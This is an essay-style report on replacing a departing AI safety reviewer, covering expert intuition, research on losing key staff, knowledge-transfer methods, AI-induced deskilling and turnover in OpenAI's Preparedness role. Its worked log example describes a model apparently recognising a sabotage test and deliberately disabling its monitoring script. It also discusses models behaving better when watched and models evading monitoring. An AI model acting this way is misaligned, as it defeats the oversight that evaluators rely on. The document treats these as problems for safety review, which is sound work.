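A's intuition is worth preserving only if it is reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition seemed excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The situation must contain regular, valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can recognise an infection before a blood test confirms it. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics many years ahead generally don't. In either case, how confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

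Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease.

Only some alignment tasks meet these conditions. A researcher who suspects a bug in a test can often find out the same day, but one who predicts whether an experiment will give a clear answer may wait weeks or months. At six experiments a year, a researcher makes only 30 such predictions in five years, and new models may have changed which cues are useful by then. Schulman's method of watching which ideas prosper supplies more examples, but an idea can prosper because it is easy to publish.

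The most important judgement is whether a reassuring result is true, and it gets the worst feedback. Suppose a team receives 100 reassuring results, five of them wrong, and only one in five of the errors it lets through is ever discovered. A reviewer who approved all 100 unread would probably hear of one mistake, and a superb reviewer who stopped four of the five bad results would probably hear of none, so neither would have much to learn from. If a reviewer blocks a release, the company may also change the model before anyone finds out whether the reviewer was right.

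Models that behave better when they recognise a test make this worse. Newer models may no longer show a cue that A learned from older ones, such as a slip in reasoning, even though the problem remains.

Researchers can create some of the missing feedback by building models with known faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Each team could learn for certain whether it was right, which rarely happens in ordinary alignment work. It is less clear how well experience with planted faults carries over to faults that arise by accident.

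So A's intuition is probably most trustworthy about whether software is working, somewhat less about which experiment to run, and least about whether a model that passed every test is safe. Kahneman and Klein noted that real experts are often unevenly skilled in this way and may not know the limits of their skill. If A has rarely found out whether past verdicts were right, the team may lose less than it thinks when A leaves. A could still be very valuable for refusing to trust results that nobody can judge yet.

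### What sudden losses have cost elsewhere

The harm a resignation does to a team is hard to measure, because people often resign from teams that are already in trouble. Economists have therefore studied losses that had nothing to do with how well the person's colleagues were doing.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang examined 112 leading life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Afterwards, the scientists' coauthors published 5 to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. It depended more on how close the coauthors' research topics were to those of the scientist who died than on whether they worked in the same place. This suggests that the loss of the scientist's ideas affected coauthors more than the loss of everyday help from a nearby colleague.

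In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) found a larger effect among inventors. They used American tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of about 4,700 people who died early, and compared them with the co-inventors of similar people who hadn't died. Eight years later, the bereaved co-inventors earned 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, and disruption at the inventor's company didn't explain most of it. Two people who have worked together for years seem to build up something that neither can easily recreate with somebody new. If the same is true in safety work, a team that loses A also loses part of what made A's closest colleague effective.

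Fabian Waldinger studied the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no evidence that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs published less after losing colleagues in their own departments, even very eminent ones. But in *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that the dismissals badly hurt doctoral students in mathematics. Raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish a dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor.

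Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) also compared how the dismissals and wartime bombing affected whole departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted for decades, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations and the department recovered. Dismissals reduced a department's output even though the remaining professors could carry on with their own work, because the department lost the output of those who had gone and trained its students less well.

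AI has seen a similar loss through voluntary departures. Stanford's AI Index (2021), using data from Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, counted 42 AI professors who left North American universities for industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. According to Mishra, Clark and Perrault's *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Jin warned at a 2019 workshop that such departures would lead to fewer AI entrepreneurs in the future. Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024) found that students from the universities that lost professors launched fewer AI start-ups and raised less money, especially when the professors had tenure or worked on deep learning.

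This is weaker evidence than a study of deaths, because the professors chose when to leave and might have left places that were already declining. Gofman and Jin checked for problems in the university or its city and thought these were unlikely to explain the result. They thought the best explanation was that the students had learned less about AI. As with the German doctoral students, much of the harm was to people who were still learning, and it appeared only years later. A safety team that checks its output six months after A leaves would miss such harm.

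### When a departure helps

A star scientist's death can also be good for a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The star's collaborators published much less in the area afterwards, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Within about five years, the newcomers had made up for the whole decline. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

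The newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. They were slower to enter fields where the star's former collaborators still influenced funding and journals. The same could happen in alignment, where a few people's taste shapes what many others work on. If a respected leader thinks some danger is unimportant, junior colleagues may not look for it while the leader is there, and the leader's departure could give them the chance. In that case, the knowledge A can't write down may include mistakes that a successor would be better off without.

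But the newcomers in the study came from a large scientific community with many laboratories and open competition for grants. A company's safety team has no comparable supply of outsiders, because people elsewhere can't see its unreleased models. Five years is also a long time for a team that may have to review a new model every few months. The departure of an important researcher might therefore help alignment research as a whole and still leave one company unable to check its next model properly.

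### From lost output to missed dangers

These studies measured papers, patents, careers and money, but not oversight. A team that loses its most sceptical reviewer might seem to improve by the usual measures, because with fewer people asking for another test it could publish more and approve models faster.

The percentages don't transfer either. A 15% fall in co-inventors' patents is an average over people who could still invent on their own or find new partners. If only A can tell a false result from a true one, losing A means the team loses nearly all of that ability until someone else learns it. The studies do support the more modest conclusion that losing an expert can do lasting damage to the people who worked with or learned from that expert.

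A team can estimate the effect on oversight by asking how many more misleading results would get through before the function recovered. Suppose A reviews 50 reassuring results a year, of which four on average are misleading, and catches three of those four. An inexperienced successor catches one, so two more get through each year. If the successor takes 18 months to become as good as A and doesn't improve until then, the team misses three more in total. Multiplying by the 44% chance of losing A within two years gives an expected increase of about 1.3 missed results. How much that matters depends on what the results were about, since one of them might be from the test that should have stopped a launch.

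All of these numbers are guesses, and the team would find it hard to correct them by watching the successor work. If A catches three bad results a year on average and they turn up at random, A will catch one or none in about one year in five. A successor who reports only one bad result in the first year might therefore be as good as A, or might have missed most of them.

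## Passing judgement on before someone leaves

Most ways of preparing a successor need A to be there, so the team has to start while nobody is planning to leave.

### Seven methods and what they cost

The table is ordered from fewest hours to most. The hours are guesses for a case where A is teaching E to judge test results on a team that reviews 50 a year.

| Method | A's time | What E gets | What E misses |
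|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | 10 hours | Steps, settings, where everything is | When to depart from the steps |
| Decision log | 12 hours a year (half an hour for each of 25 hard results) | A's reasons and the options A rejected | Signs A reacted to without noticing |
| Library of past cases | 20 hours for 10 cases | Practice on real problems with known answers | New kinds of problem, and old errors nobody found |
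| Structured interviews | 25 hours for 10 incidents | What A noticed, expected and worried about | Whatever A can't recall |
| Shadowing | 40 hours over two months | Habits A would never think to mention | Practice in deciding |
| Joint review | 50 hours a year | Feedback on E's own verdicts | Rare cases, and any mistakes E and A share |
| Two people in the role | 250 hours over three months | Contacts, and experience of being responsible | Anything that doesn't happen in those months |

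The first four together take less than two weeks of A's time. A three-month overlap takes far more, and the team also pays two people for one job.

Procedures mainly help someone repeat what A already does. *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants in a 2019 workshop on research software thought a program's core developers were usually the only people well placed to change it, partly because they remembered design decisions nobody had documented. Similarly, E could follow a manual for running the tests perfectly and still not know why the test has 400 runs, or whether 200 would be enough.

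### One log entry, written twice

Suppose the team tests whether a new model will sabotage its own supervision. The model gets a coding job and has the chance to switch off the script that monitors it. A's log entry might normally look like this:

> 14 March: The new model had 2 failures in 400 runs of the sabotage test, compared with 12 for the old model. The new model may be recognising the test. It is approved for internal use only and needs more runs before release.

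The entry is accurate, and E could do very little with it. Here is the same decision with the reasoning left in:

> 14 March: The new model failed the sabotage test in 2 of 400 runs, against 12 for the old model. I didn't trust the drop because the model's notes in the clean runs were oddly tidy, as if written for an inspector. I searched for mentions of being tested and found them in 31 runs, against 4 for the old model. B then rebuilt 100 of the tasks with real file names and a messy project history, and the model switched off the script in 3 of them, the same 3% rate as the old model. With so few failures, the difference between the original and rebuilt tasks could still be luck (a split this lopsided has about a 6% chance). I considered approving on the headline number, but the failures fell just as the mentions of testing rose. I also considered dropping the 31 runs and recounting, but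 that only works if the model always mentions it when it spots a test, and I doubt it does. Blocking the model completely seemed too much for three failures, especially as the script had crashed in one of them and the model may just have been cleaning up. I'm therefore approving internal use only, and someone will read every run where the script stops. B will do 400 more realistic runs. With 4 failures or fewer, I'd approve release. With 12 or more, I'd say the model is no better than the old one. In between, we'll read all the failures before deciding. I'm 65% confident that most of the improvement isn't real. 2 April: The model failed in 9 of the 400 new runs. C and I read the failures and six looked deliberate, so I didn't approve release.

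E now knows which detail made A suspicious, why the tempting recount wouldn't settle anything, and how many failures A had been willing to accept before seeing the new runs. The team can also use the 65% later to check whether A's confidence tends to be justified.

E can also find a mistake that nobody could have spotted from the short entry. A compared the new model's failure rate on realistic tasks with the old model's failure rate on the original ones. The old model might also have failed more than 3% of the realistic tasks, in which case the new one could be a real improvement.

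However well a log is written, it may list rejected options that A never considered. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes experts as recognising a situation as typical, thinking of the usual response and checking whether it would work. They move to a second option only if the first fails, and never compare the two side by side. If A works like this, A may fill in a box for "rejected options" with an answer made up afterwards. The model came from firefighters with minutes or seconds to act, and A has days, so A probably does compare options some of the time. It still seems safer to ask what a less experienced person would have chosen, because A can answer that without pretending to have considered that option at the time.

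The best entries can go into a case library once the outcome is known. E should look at the evidence and write down a verdict before reading A's. The library should include cases that A got wrong, so that E doesn't just learn to agree with A.

### Interviewing the expert

Gary Klein, whose work on the intuition of firefighters and nurses came up earlier, also developed an interview technique for getting at knowledge that experts don't volunteer. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, he and two colleagues designed it with fireground commanders for the US Army's research institute. The interviewer asks about one real, difficult incident and goes over it several times. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four passes, which they call sweeps:

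1. A chooses an incident in which A made the decision and the decision affected what happened. A then tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly keeps quiet.
2. The interviewer tells the story back, and A corrects it. Together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points. One interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick its key scenes.
3. They go through the story again, stopping at each turning point. What did A notice? What did A expect to happen next? What else did A want to know?
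4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a novice would have done, or what A would do differently now.

Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents that someone with less experience might have been unable to handle. They preferred incidents from the past three months, but found that people remembered critical ones well even after a year or more. They also asked whether anything had reminded the expert of an earlier case. One fire commander had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard crashing into the street when its supports burned away, a memory he probably would not have thought to include in a handover document.

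In the sabotage case, E would use the third pass to ask what "oddly tidy" means. A might compare two transcripts and discover that the suspicious one explains every step and never mentions a dead end, a pattern E can then look for.

The interviews take fairly little time. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, 31 emergency responders gave just over 51 hours of interviews, or about an hour and 40 minutes each. Analysing the recordings takes longer, but somebody other than A can do it. The interviewer needs to know the field well enough to follow the story, so E is a natural choice.

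There is decent evidence that training based on such interviews works. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies of training designed with these methods, in which the average effect was 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person trained this way would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. I expect a smaller benefit in small AI safety teams, because much of the successful work was in medicine, aviation and the military, where a course can serve many trainees and instructors can usually tell whether someone performed the task correctly.

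The method also doesn't test whether the expert is right. Brown and colleagues write that the interviewer's job is to understand how the expert reached a choice, not to judge whether it was valid. If A has been wrong about tidy notes for years, a good interview will pass on that error.

### Working side by side

A successor who shadows a colleague learns things that neither of them would think to ask about. Physicists in Glasgow, for example, needed weeks in the same room as someone who could already measure sapphire crystals to learn how to do it themselves. The drawback is that a successor can watch a colleague for two months without making any decisions.

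Joint review fixes this if E commits to a verdict before hearing A's. Both read the same result, each writes down a conclusion and a reason, and then they compare. If they discuss the result before writing anything down, E will probably drift towards A's view, and neither will find out what E would have missed. They should spend most of the hour on disagreements, including the ones where E turns out to be right.

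In an overlap, E makes the decisions and A is available for questions. The overlap works better if A is sometimes unavailable. A fortnight's holiday shows which questions E can't answer and gets the head of releases used to phoning E.

AI safety mentoring programmes use a compressed version of joint review. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months of supervised research. In a weekly meeting, a mentor can point out that an experiment won't distinguish between two explanations, which the newcomer might otherwise have taken a month to discover. This plausibly helps newcomers develop research judgement faster, but the programmes' follow-ups have mostly counted jobs and publications. Strong applicants might have got both without the programme, and neither shows whether someone can tell a misleading safety result from a sound one.

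### What hospitals, nuclear plants and software groups have found

Hospitals have the best data on handovers, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. Many use I-PASS, which prompts the outgoing doctor to cover how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, what still needs doing, and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* recounts that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% when I-PASS's developers introduced it in nine training programmes in the United States and Canada.

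Later work is more mixed. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 handovers and found improvements on eight of nine measures of quality that lasted 18 months. They found no significant difference in readmissions or in several complications. These outcomes may be too rare, or depend too little on handovers, for a study of that size to detect a change. Still, the study shows that a team can get much better at filling in a handover form without any visible effect on the patient outcomes the form is meant to improve.

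The main difficulty is getting people to keep to the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a hospital where an electronic tool raised compliance among trainees from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says the benefits are clear for doctors in training, but it is less certain whether more experienced doctors will keep using the format.

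I-PASS is a method for handing over the facts of a case between two people who can both already do the job, so it is a good model for handing over A's unfinished reviews. If A leaves on a Friday with three results half examined, E needs to know how serious each one is, what A was waiting for and what would be alarming, and should repeat this back to A. The handover won't teach E to recognise another result that needs examining.

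Nuclear plant operators have thought harder than most organisations about which knowledge to save. The Tennessee Valley Authority's programme and the IAEA's guidance are good sources of methods but don't include controlled comparisons of how successors performed. The best evidence from the nuclear field is probably the trouble with Fogbank, where delays used up much of the planned practice time.

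The research software groups in Arora and colleagues' report recommended cross-training, solid documentation, and training replacements continuously, before anyone leaves. They also wanted project leaders to be able to finish the work themselves if necessary. They said large groups absorb a departure easily, which doesn't help a team of six. These are the considered opinions of people who have dealt with departures, and nobody at the workshop measured whether the advice worked.

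Reasonable evidence supports structured interviews and a fixed handover format, but not much supports anything else on the list. No study compares the seven methods for a job like A's. If A had only 40 hours to spare, I would spend about 10 on interviews and most of the rest on joint review, because it takes the least time of the methods that have E make decisions and immediately learn what A would have done.

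### Using AI to capture what A knows

AI reduces the work involved in several of these methods. The simplest use is search. An AI system with access to the team's logs, messages and old reports could answer "has A ever held up a release over a result like this?" in seconds, with links to the originals.

An AI could also do some of the interviewing. Within minutes of A making a decision, rather than months later, it could ask three or four of Klein's questions and draft the log entry from the answers. A would only have to correct the draft. The AI could also ask about things that a colleague would be embarrassed not to know.

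The most ambitious use is to train a system on A's past reviews so that it can predict what A would have said. After A has gone, E could compare their own judgements with its predictions. Such a system can score well and still be useless. In the earlier example, four of the 50 results each year are misleading and A catches three. If A approves the other 47, a system that approves all 50 would match A's decisions 94% of the time and catch none of the misleading results. The team would have to test the system on the results that A stopped, and there are only three of those a year.

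More data of the same kind won't solve this. If A never recorded why a result looked wrong, a good model might guess the reason from the transcript A was reading, but once A has left, neither E nor the model can ask A whether the guess was right. A's verdicts also concern past models, and the next model may fail in a way that A never saw.

A more awkward problem arises when the AI reviewer is the model under review or a closely related one. The reviewer may share that model's blind spots or, in a bad case, the disposition that the test is meant to find. Lee and colleagues complain that chip designers now let AI generate both a design and its tests, breaking an old rule to keep the two separate. A safety team has even more reason to follow that rule. It also needs to keep A's logs out of training data, because a future model trained on an explanation of why tidy notes look suspicious would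 learn to write messier ones.

Even a sound AI reviewer can make E worse at the job if E reads its verdict first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy dropped sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion, and even physicians trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. E should therefore write down a verdict before looking at the AI's, as E would with A's in a joint review.

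### Whether people lose skill when AI does the work

If AI does most of the reviewing, E might never get good at it, and A might get worse. That may be a bigger problem for E than the difficulty of learning from A.

The evidence people cite most often comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres started using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients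 after. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

A drop of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it. There are several reasons to doubt that it did:

- The doctors were much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that less time or more fatigue could explain the result. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill so quickly.
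- Other measures barely moved. The number of adenomas per examination fell, but not significantly, and the number of advanced ones stayed the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that this is hard to square with a real loss of skill.
- The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest, which is what chance alone would tend to produce. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this.
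- Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived. Perhaps they had become careless in both kinds of examination, but a change in the patients or the workload would also lower both figures.

The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped distinguish haste from lost skill. In their reply to letters about the study, they called it hypothesis-generating.

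A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but the improvement didn't clearly last once they stopped using it.

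Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect might be a habit that wears off. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

Neither study makes quite the right comparison to measure deskilling, because neither had a group that continued working without AI over the same months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions without the AI than the same people would have made if they had never used it.

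For people who are still learning, the evidence is a bit more worrying. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively, and they weren't significantly faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. How much they had thought for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked. (People who find puzzles hard also ask for more help, so some of the difference may have been there from the start.)

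Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, but an AI that points out what a trainee has overlooked is giving feedback, which E is short of.

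Overall, I guess that AI probably does little harm to A, whose skill is decades, or at least years, old, but it could do E quite a lot of harm if E mostly approves the AI's conclusions.

### The practice a successor needs

Some lost skills don't matter. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people sensibly turn their attention elsewhere, as they did with calculators. The danger is when nobody can do what the job requires if the tool is missing or misleading. They proposed regularly working with the AI switched off and separately recording how well people perform with and without it.

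E therefore doesn't need to write test software by hand, but does need to read raw transcripts, decide whether a test was realistic and choose what to check next, because those skills would reveal a mistake by the AI.

Live work won't give E enough practice at catching misleading results. If E reviews a quarter of the year's 50 results without AI, that's about 12, and on the earlier numbers only one of them will be misleading.

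Old cases and planted flaws (errors a colleague inserts on purpose) can fill the gap. Ten cases a month, half of them misleading, would give E 60 misleading examples a year. At an hour each, the cases would take 10 hours a month of E's time and very little of A's, except when the two disagree. Someone who practises on material that is half bad may start seeing problems everywhere, so the share of misleading cases should vary, and E should know that real results are wrong much less often.

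Ten a month is a guess, and nobody has worked out the right number for this kind of work. It would be sensible to start with more while A is still around to argue with, and cut back if E's verdicts without AI stay as good as those with it.

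## Choosing a successor and testing their judgement

By the time A leaves, E may have had a year of practice at judging test results. Somebody still has to decide whether to give A's job to E, hire from outside, appoint an interim head while the company searches, or divide the job among several people.

### Four ways to fill the post

An inside deputy can start the next morning. E already has access to the models and knows which engineer to call, and the team can compare E with A on the same material before it commits. But E learned the job from A and may have learned A's mistakes too, or may share A's reasons for leaving. Promotion can also leave another duty on the map uncovered. E had few other duties, so promoting E leaves little to reassign, whereas promoting D would mean finding someone else to write the launch reports.

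An outsider is more likely to notice a mistake that the whole team makes. But the field has only several hundred technical specialists, so a search can take months. Candidates are also hard to test because the company cannot show them confidential results from an unreleased model. Once hired, an outsider won't know the people whose help they need.

Appointing an interim head keeps one person accountable during the search. But colleagues who dislike an interim head's decision can wait for the next head, and an interim head who wants the permanent job may be reluctant to upset the executives who will fill it. The company can reduce both problems by giving A's full powers to the interim head in writing and setting an end date for the appointment.

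Splitting the role makes sense when nobody can do all of it. E might judge the results while D argues with executives about them. The team also wouldn't lose the whole role if one of them resigned. The split works badly if a danger is outside both people's subjects, or if each assumes that the other has reported it.

### The head of Preparedness at OpenAI

Since late 2023 OpenAI has tried several of these arrangements for a single post, the head of its Preparedness team.

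| Period | Head | Background | Gap before a new head | Team's formal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | MIT professor | None apparent | Ran the tests, reported monthly to the board, could request urgent review |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Manager since 2009; earlier led responsible AI at Facebook | About ten months | Unchanged on paper until he left |
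| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | AI safety work at Anthropic | Four months so far | No decision-making role listed for the team |
| Since the end of July 2026 | Nobody named | Separate leads for each kind of risk | | OpenAI was rewriting the rules in August |

In December 2023, Aleksander Mądry told a Senate forum that his team was driving OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published the same month, the team designed and ran the tests, kept a scorecard of each model's dangers, and reported every month to the company's leaders, the board and a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask the committee to deal with it urgently.

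But the committee could not stop a launch. The chief executive, or someone they chose, made the final decision and could do so without the committee. Only the board could reverse that decision.

So if Mądry could get things stopped, it was because of his standing with senior people. A former senior employee told Obsolete that for a time nobody else in a safety role at the company "was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion about an unspecified period and may be unfair to his colleagues. If it's right, though, OpenAI couldn't pass on much of Mądry's power by giving someone else his title.

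Candela took over in the month that OpenAI moved Mądry to other research, so the post doesn't seem to have been vacant. Candela was an experienced manager who, by his own account, hadn't written code at work for about 11 years, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team from day to day. This in effect split the role, with Candela providing seniority and Patwardhan handling the technical work. Candela held the post for about eight months. In late March 2025 he became an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare because he wanted to get back to building things.

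OpenAI had started transferring the team's powers to other groups before he left. A company spokesperson told Obsolete in mid-April that OpenAI had brought all governance of these risks under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for two months. Several teams now shared the testing and the work on safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, made the change formal. It lists the decision-making roles of the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and a board committee, but not those of the Preparedness team. The 2023 version allowed "the Preparedness team" to request an urgent review, and the new version replaces that phrase with "we".

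Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve for one year, though the company's leaders can reappoint them. Regular turnover makes members practise handing over their work while their predecessors are still at the company. A team that replaces people only when they resign doesn't get this practice. However, a member may leave the group just after becoming good at the job. The framework doesn't name the members, so outsiders can't check how much experience the group keeps from year to year.

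OpenAI did not name a new head of preparedness for about ten months. It advertised the post in late December 2025, and Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) put the salary at $550,000. The listing, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), asked for someone to lead the technical strategy and execution of the framework. Under the 2025 rules, though, the advisory group made recommendations on launches and the leadership made the decisions.

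Work continued in the meantime. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, published in July 2025, four months into the vacancy, shows the company applying its stronger biological safeguards to a product for the first time. This suggests the tests themselves didn't depend on having a head. It is harder to know whether anyone missed having a senior person to argue for another week of testing.

VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reported that Sam Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro's appointment on 3 February 2026. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro held the post for less than six months. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the departure of Johannes Heidecke, who led safety across the company.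 At the end of that month, OpenAI also reorganised Preparedness.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but a spokesperson told The Next Web that it hadn't, and that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Scandinaro stayed to work on a narrower subject, the implications of AI that improves itself. By early December OpenAI hadn't publicly named another head of Preparedness.

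A good argument for splitting the work by subject is that people who build a system often understand its dangers better than a central team does. But the dangers interact. OpenAI's 2025 framework warned that a model good at both hacking and working alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. Someone has to consider the findings on hacking and autonomous work together, and under the present arrangement that is presumably Jain, who also has to run the rest of safety.

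The new arrangement was soon tested when OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, in early August because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so the formal powers may have changed again. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first the company had placed at that level. Evidently, somebody at OpenAI could still reach an unwelcome verdict and get the company to act on it. OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, so it's unclear whether the credit belongs to the new structure or to people who had learned the job in the old one.

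OpenAI had no publicly named head of Preparedness for about 14 of the 36 months to early December 2026, and none of the three heads lasted a year. If a successor needs 18 months to become as good as A, as in the earlier example, none of them had enough time. Their tenures were too short to judge any of the three appointments by its results. Two of the three exits also came with a change in the team's powers, so a person taking the title in 2026 took on a different job from the one Mądry had in 2023.

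### Whether good performance moves with the person

Scandinaro came from a direct competitor, which is about as close as an outsider's experience can get. Even so, it is uncertain how much of someone's performance carries over to a new employer. The best-known evidence comes from stock analysts, because clients rank them publicly every year.

Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), they reported that 46% of those who changed banks did poorly the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and hadn't fully recovered five years later.

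Star status partly reflects a lucky year, so some decline is likely wherever stars work. But luck can't easily explain the whole pattern, because Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda found in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) that the decline depended on where the analysts went and with whom. Performance fell most among those who moved to a bank with weaker resources. Analysts who moved between similar banks performed worse for about two years. Those who joined a better bank, or brought colleagues with them, showed no significant decline.

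The rankings are votes by clients, who may reward an analyst for being easy to reach as well as for being right. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), by Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano, used a more objective measure, whether heart patients survived. Many surgeons operate at more than one hospital, so they could compare the same surgeon's results at different hospitals over the same period. Their data covered 38,577 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. About 3% of the patients died.

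The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the better that surgeon's patients fared there. Operations at other hospitals made no detectable difference. A surgeon's hands are the same in both buildings, so the benefit probably came from knowing the nurses, the anaesthetists and the local routines. (A hospital might also send more patients to surgeons whose results there were already improving, which would produce some of the same pattern.)

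A safety researcher who changes companies loses similar things, and has to learn new test software and find out which colleagues exaggerate. Neither study measured judgement about AI, so the 20% figure is not a forecast, but it can be used to illustrate the comparison. Suppose an outside candidate would have found 16 of 20 flaws in their old job, while E finds 11. Reducing the outsider's score by 20% leaves about 13, which is still higher than E's. An outside hire can therefore be the right choice even after a realistic reduction, provided the team can manage during the search.

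The studies also suggest some ways to reduce the discount. A company could hire two people who already work well together, though this may wreck the team they leave. It can give a new head good support, because the performance of analysts who moved to better-resourced banks didn't decline. And it should test the new head again after a few months in the job, because an interview score is a weak guide to how they will do with unfamiliar tools.

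### A test with planted flaws

References and interviews mostly show whether people like a candidate. A more direct test of judgement is for A and E to review the same material, which contains planted flaws, without seeing each other's verdicts.

B could prepare the test from old evaluation reports and transcripts. In one report, B might swap the scores of the old and new models. In another, the software might count a crashed run as a refusal, which would make the model look safer than it was. A and E each write down whether they would trust the result, where the problem is and why. Someone then removes their names and scores the answers against B's list of flaws. A reviewer who rejects a bad report for the wrong reason shouldn't get credit for finding the flaw.

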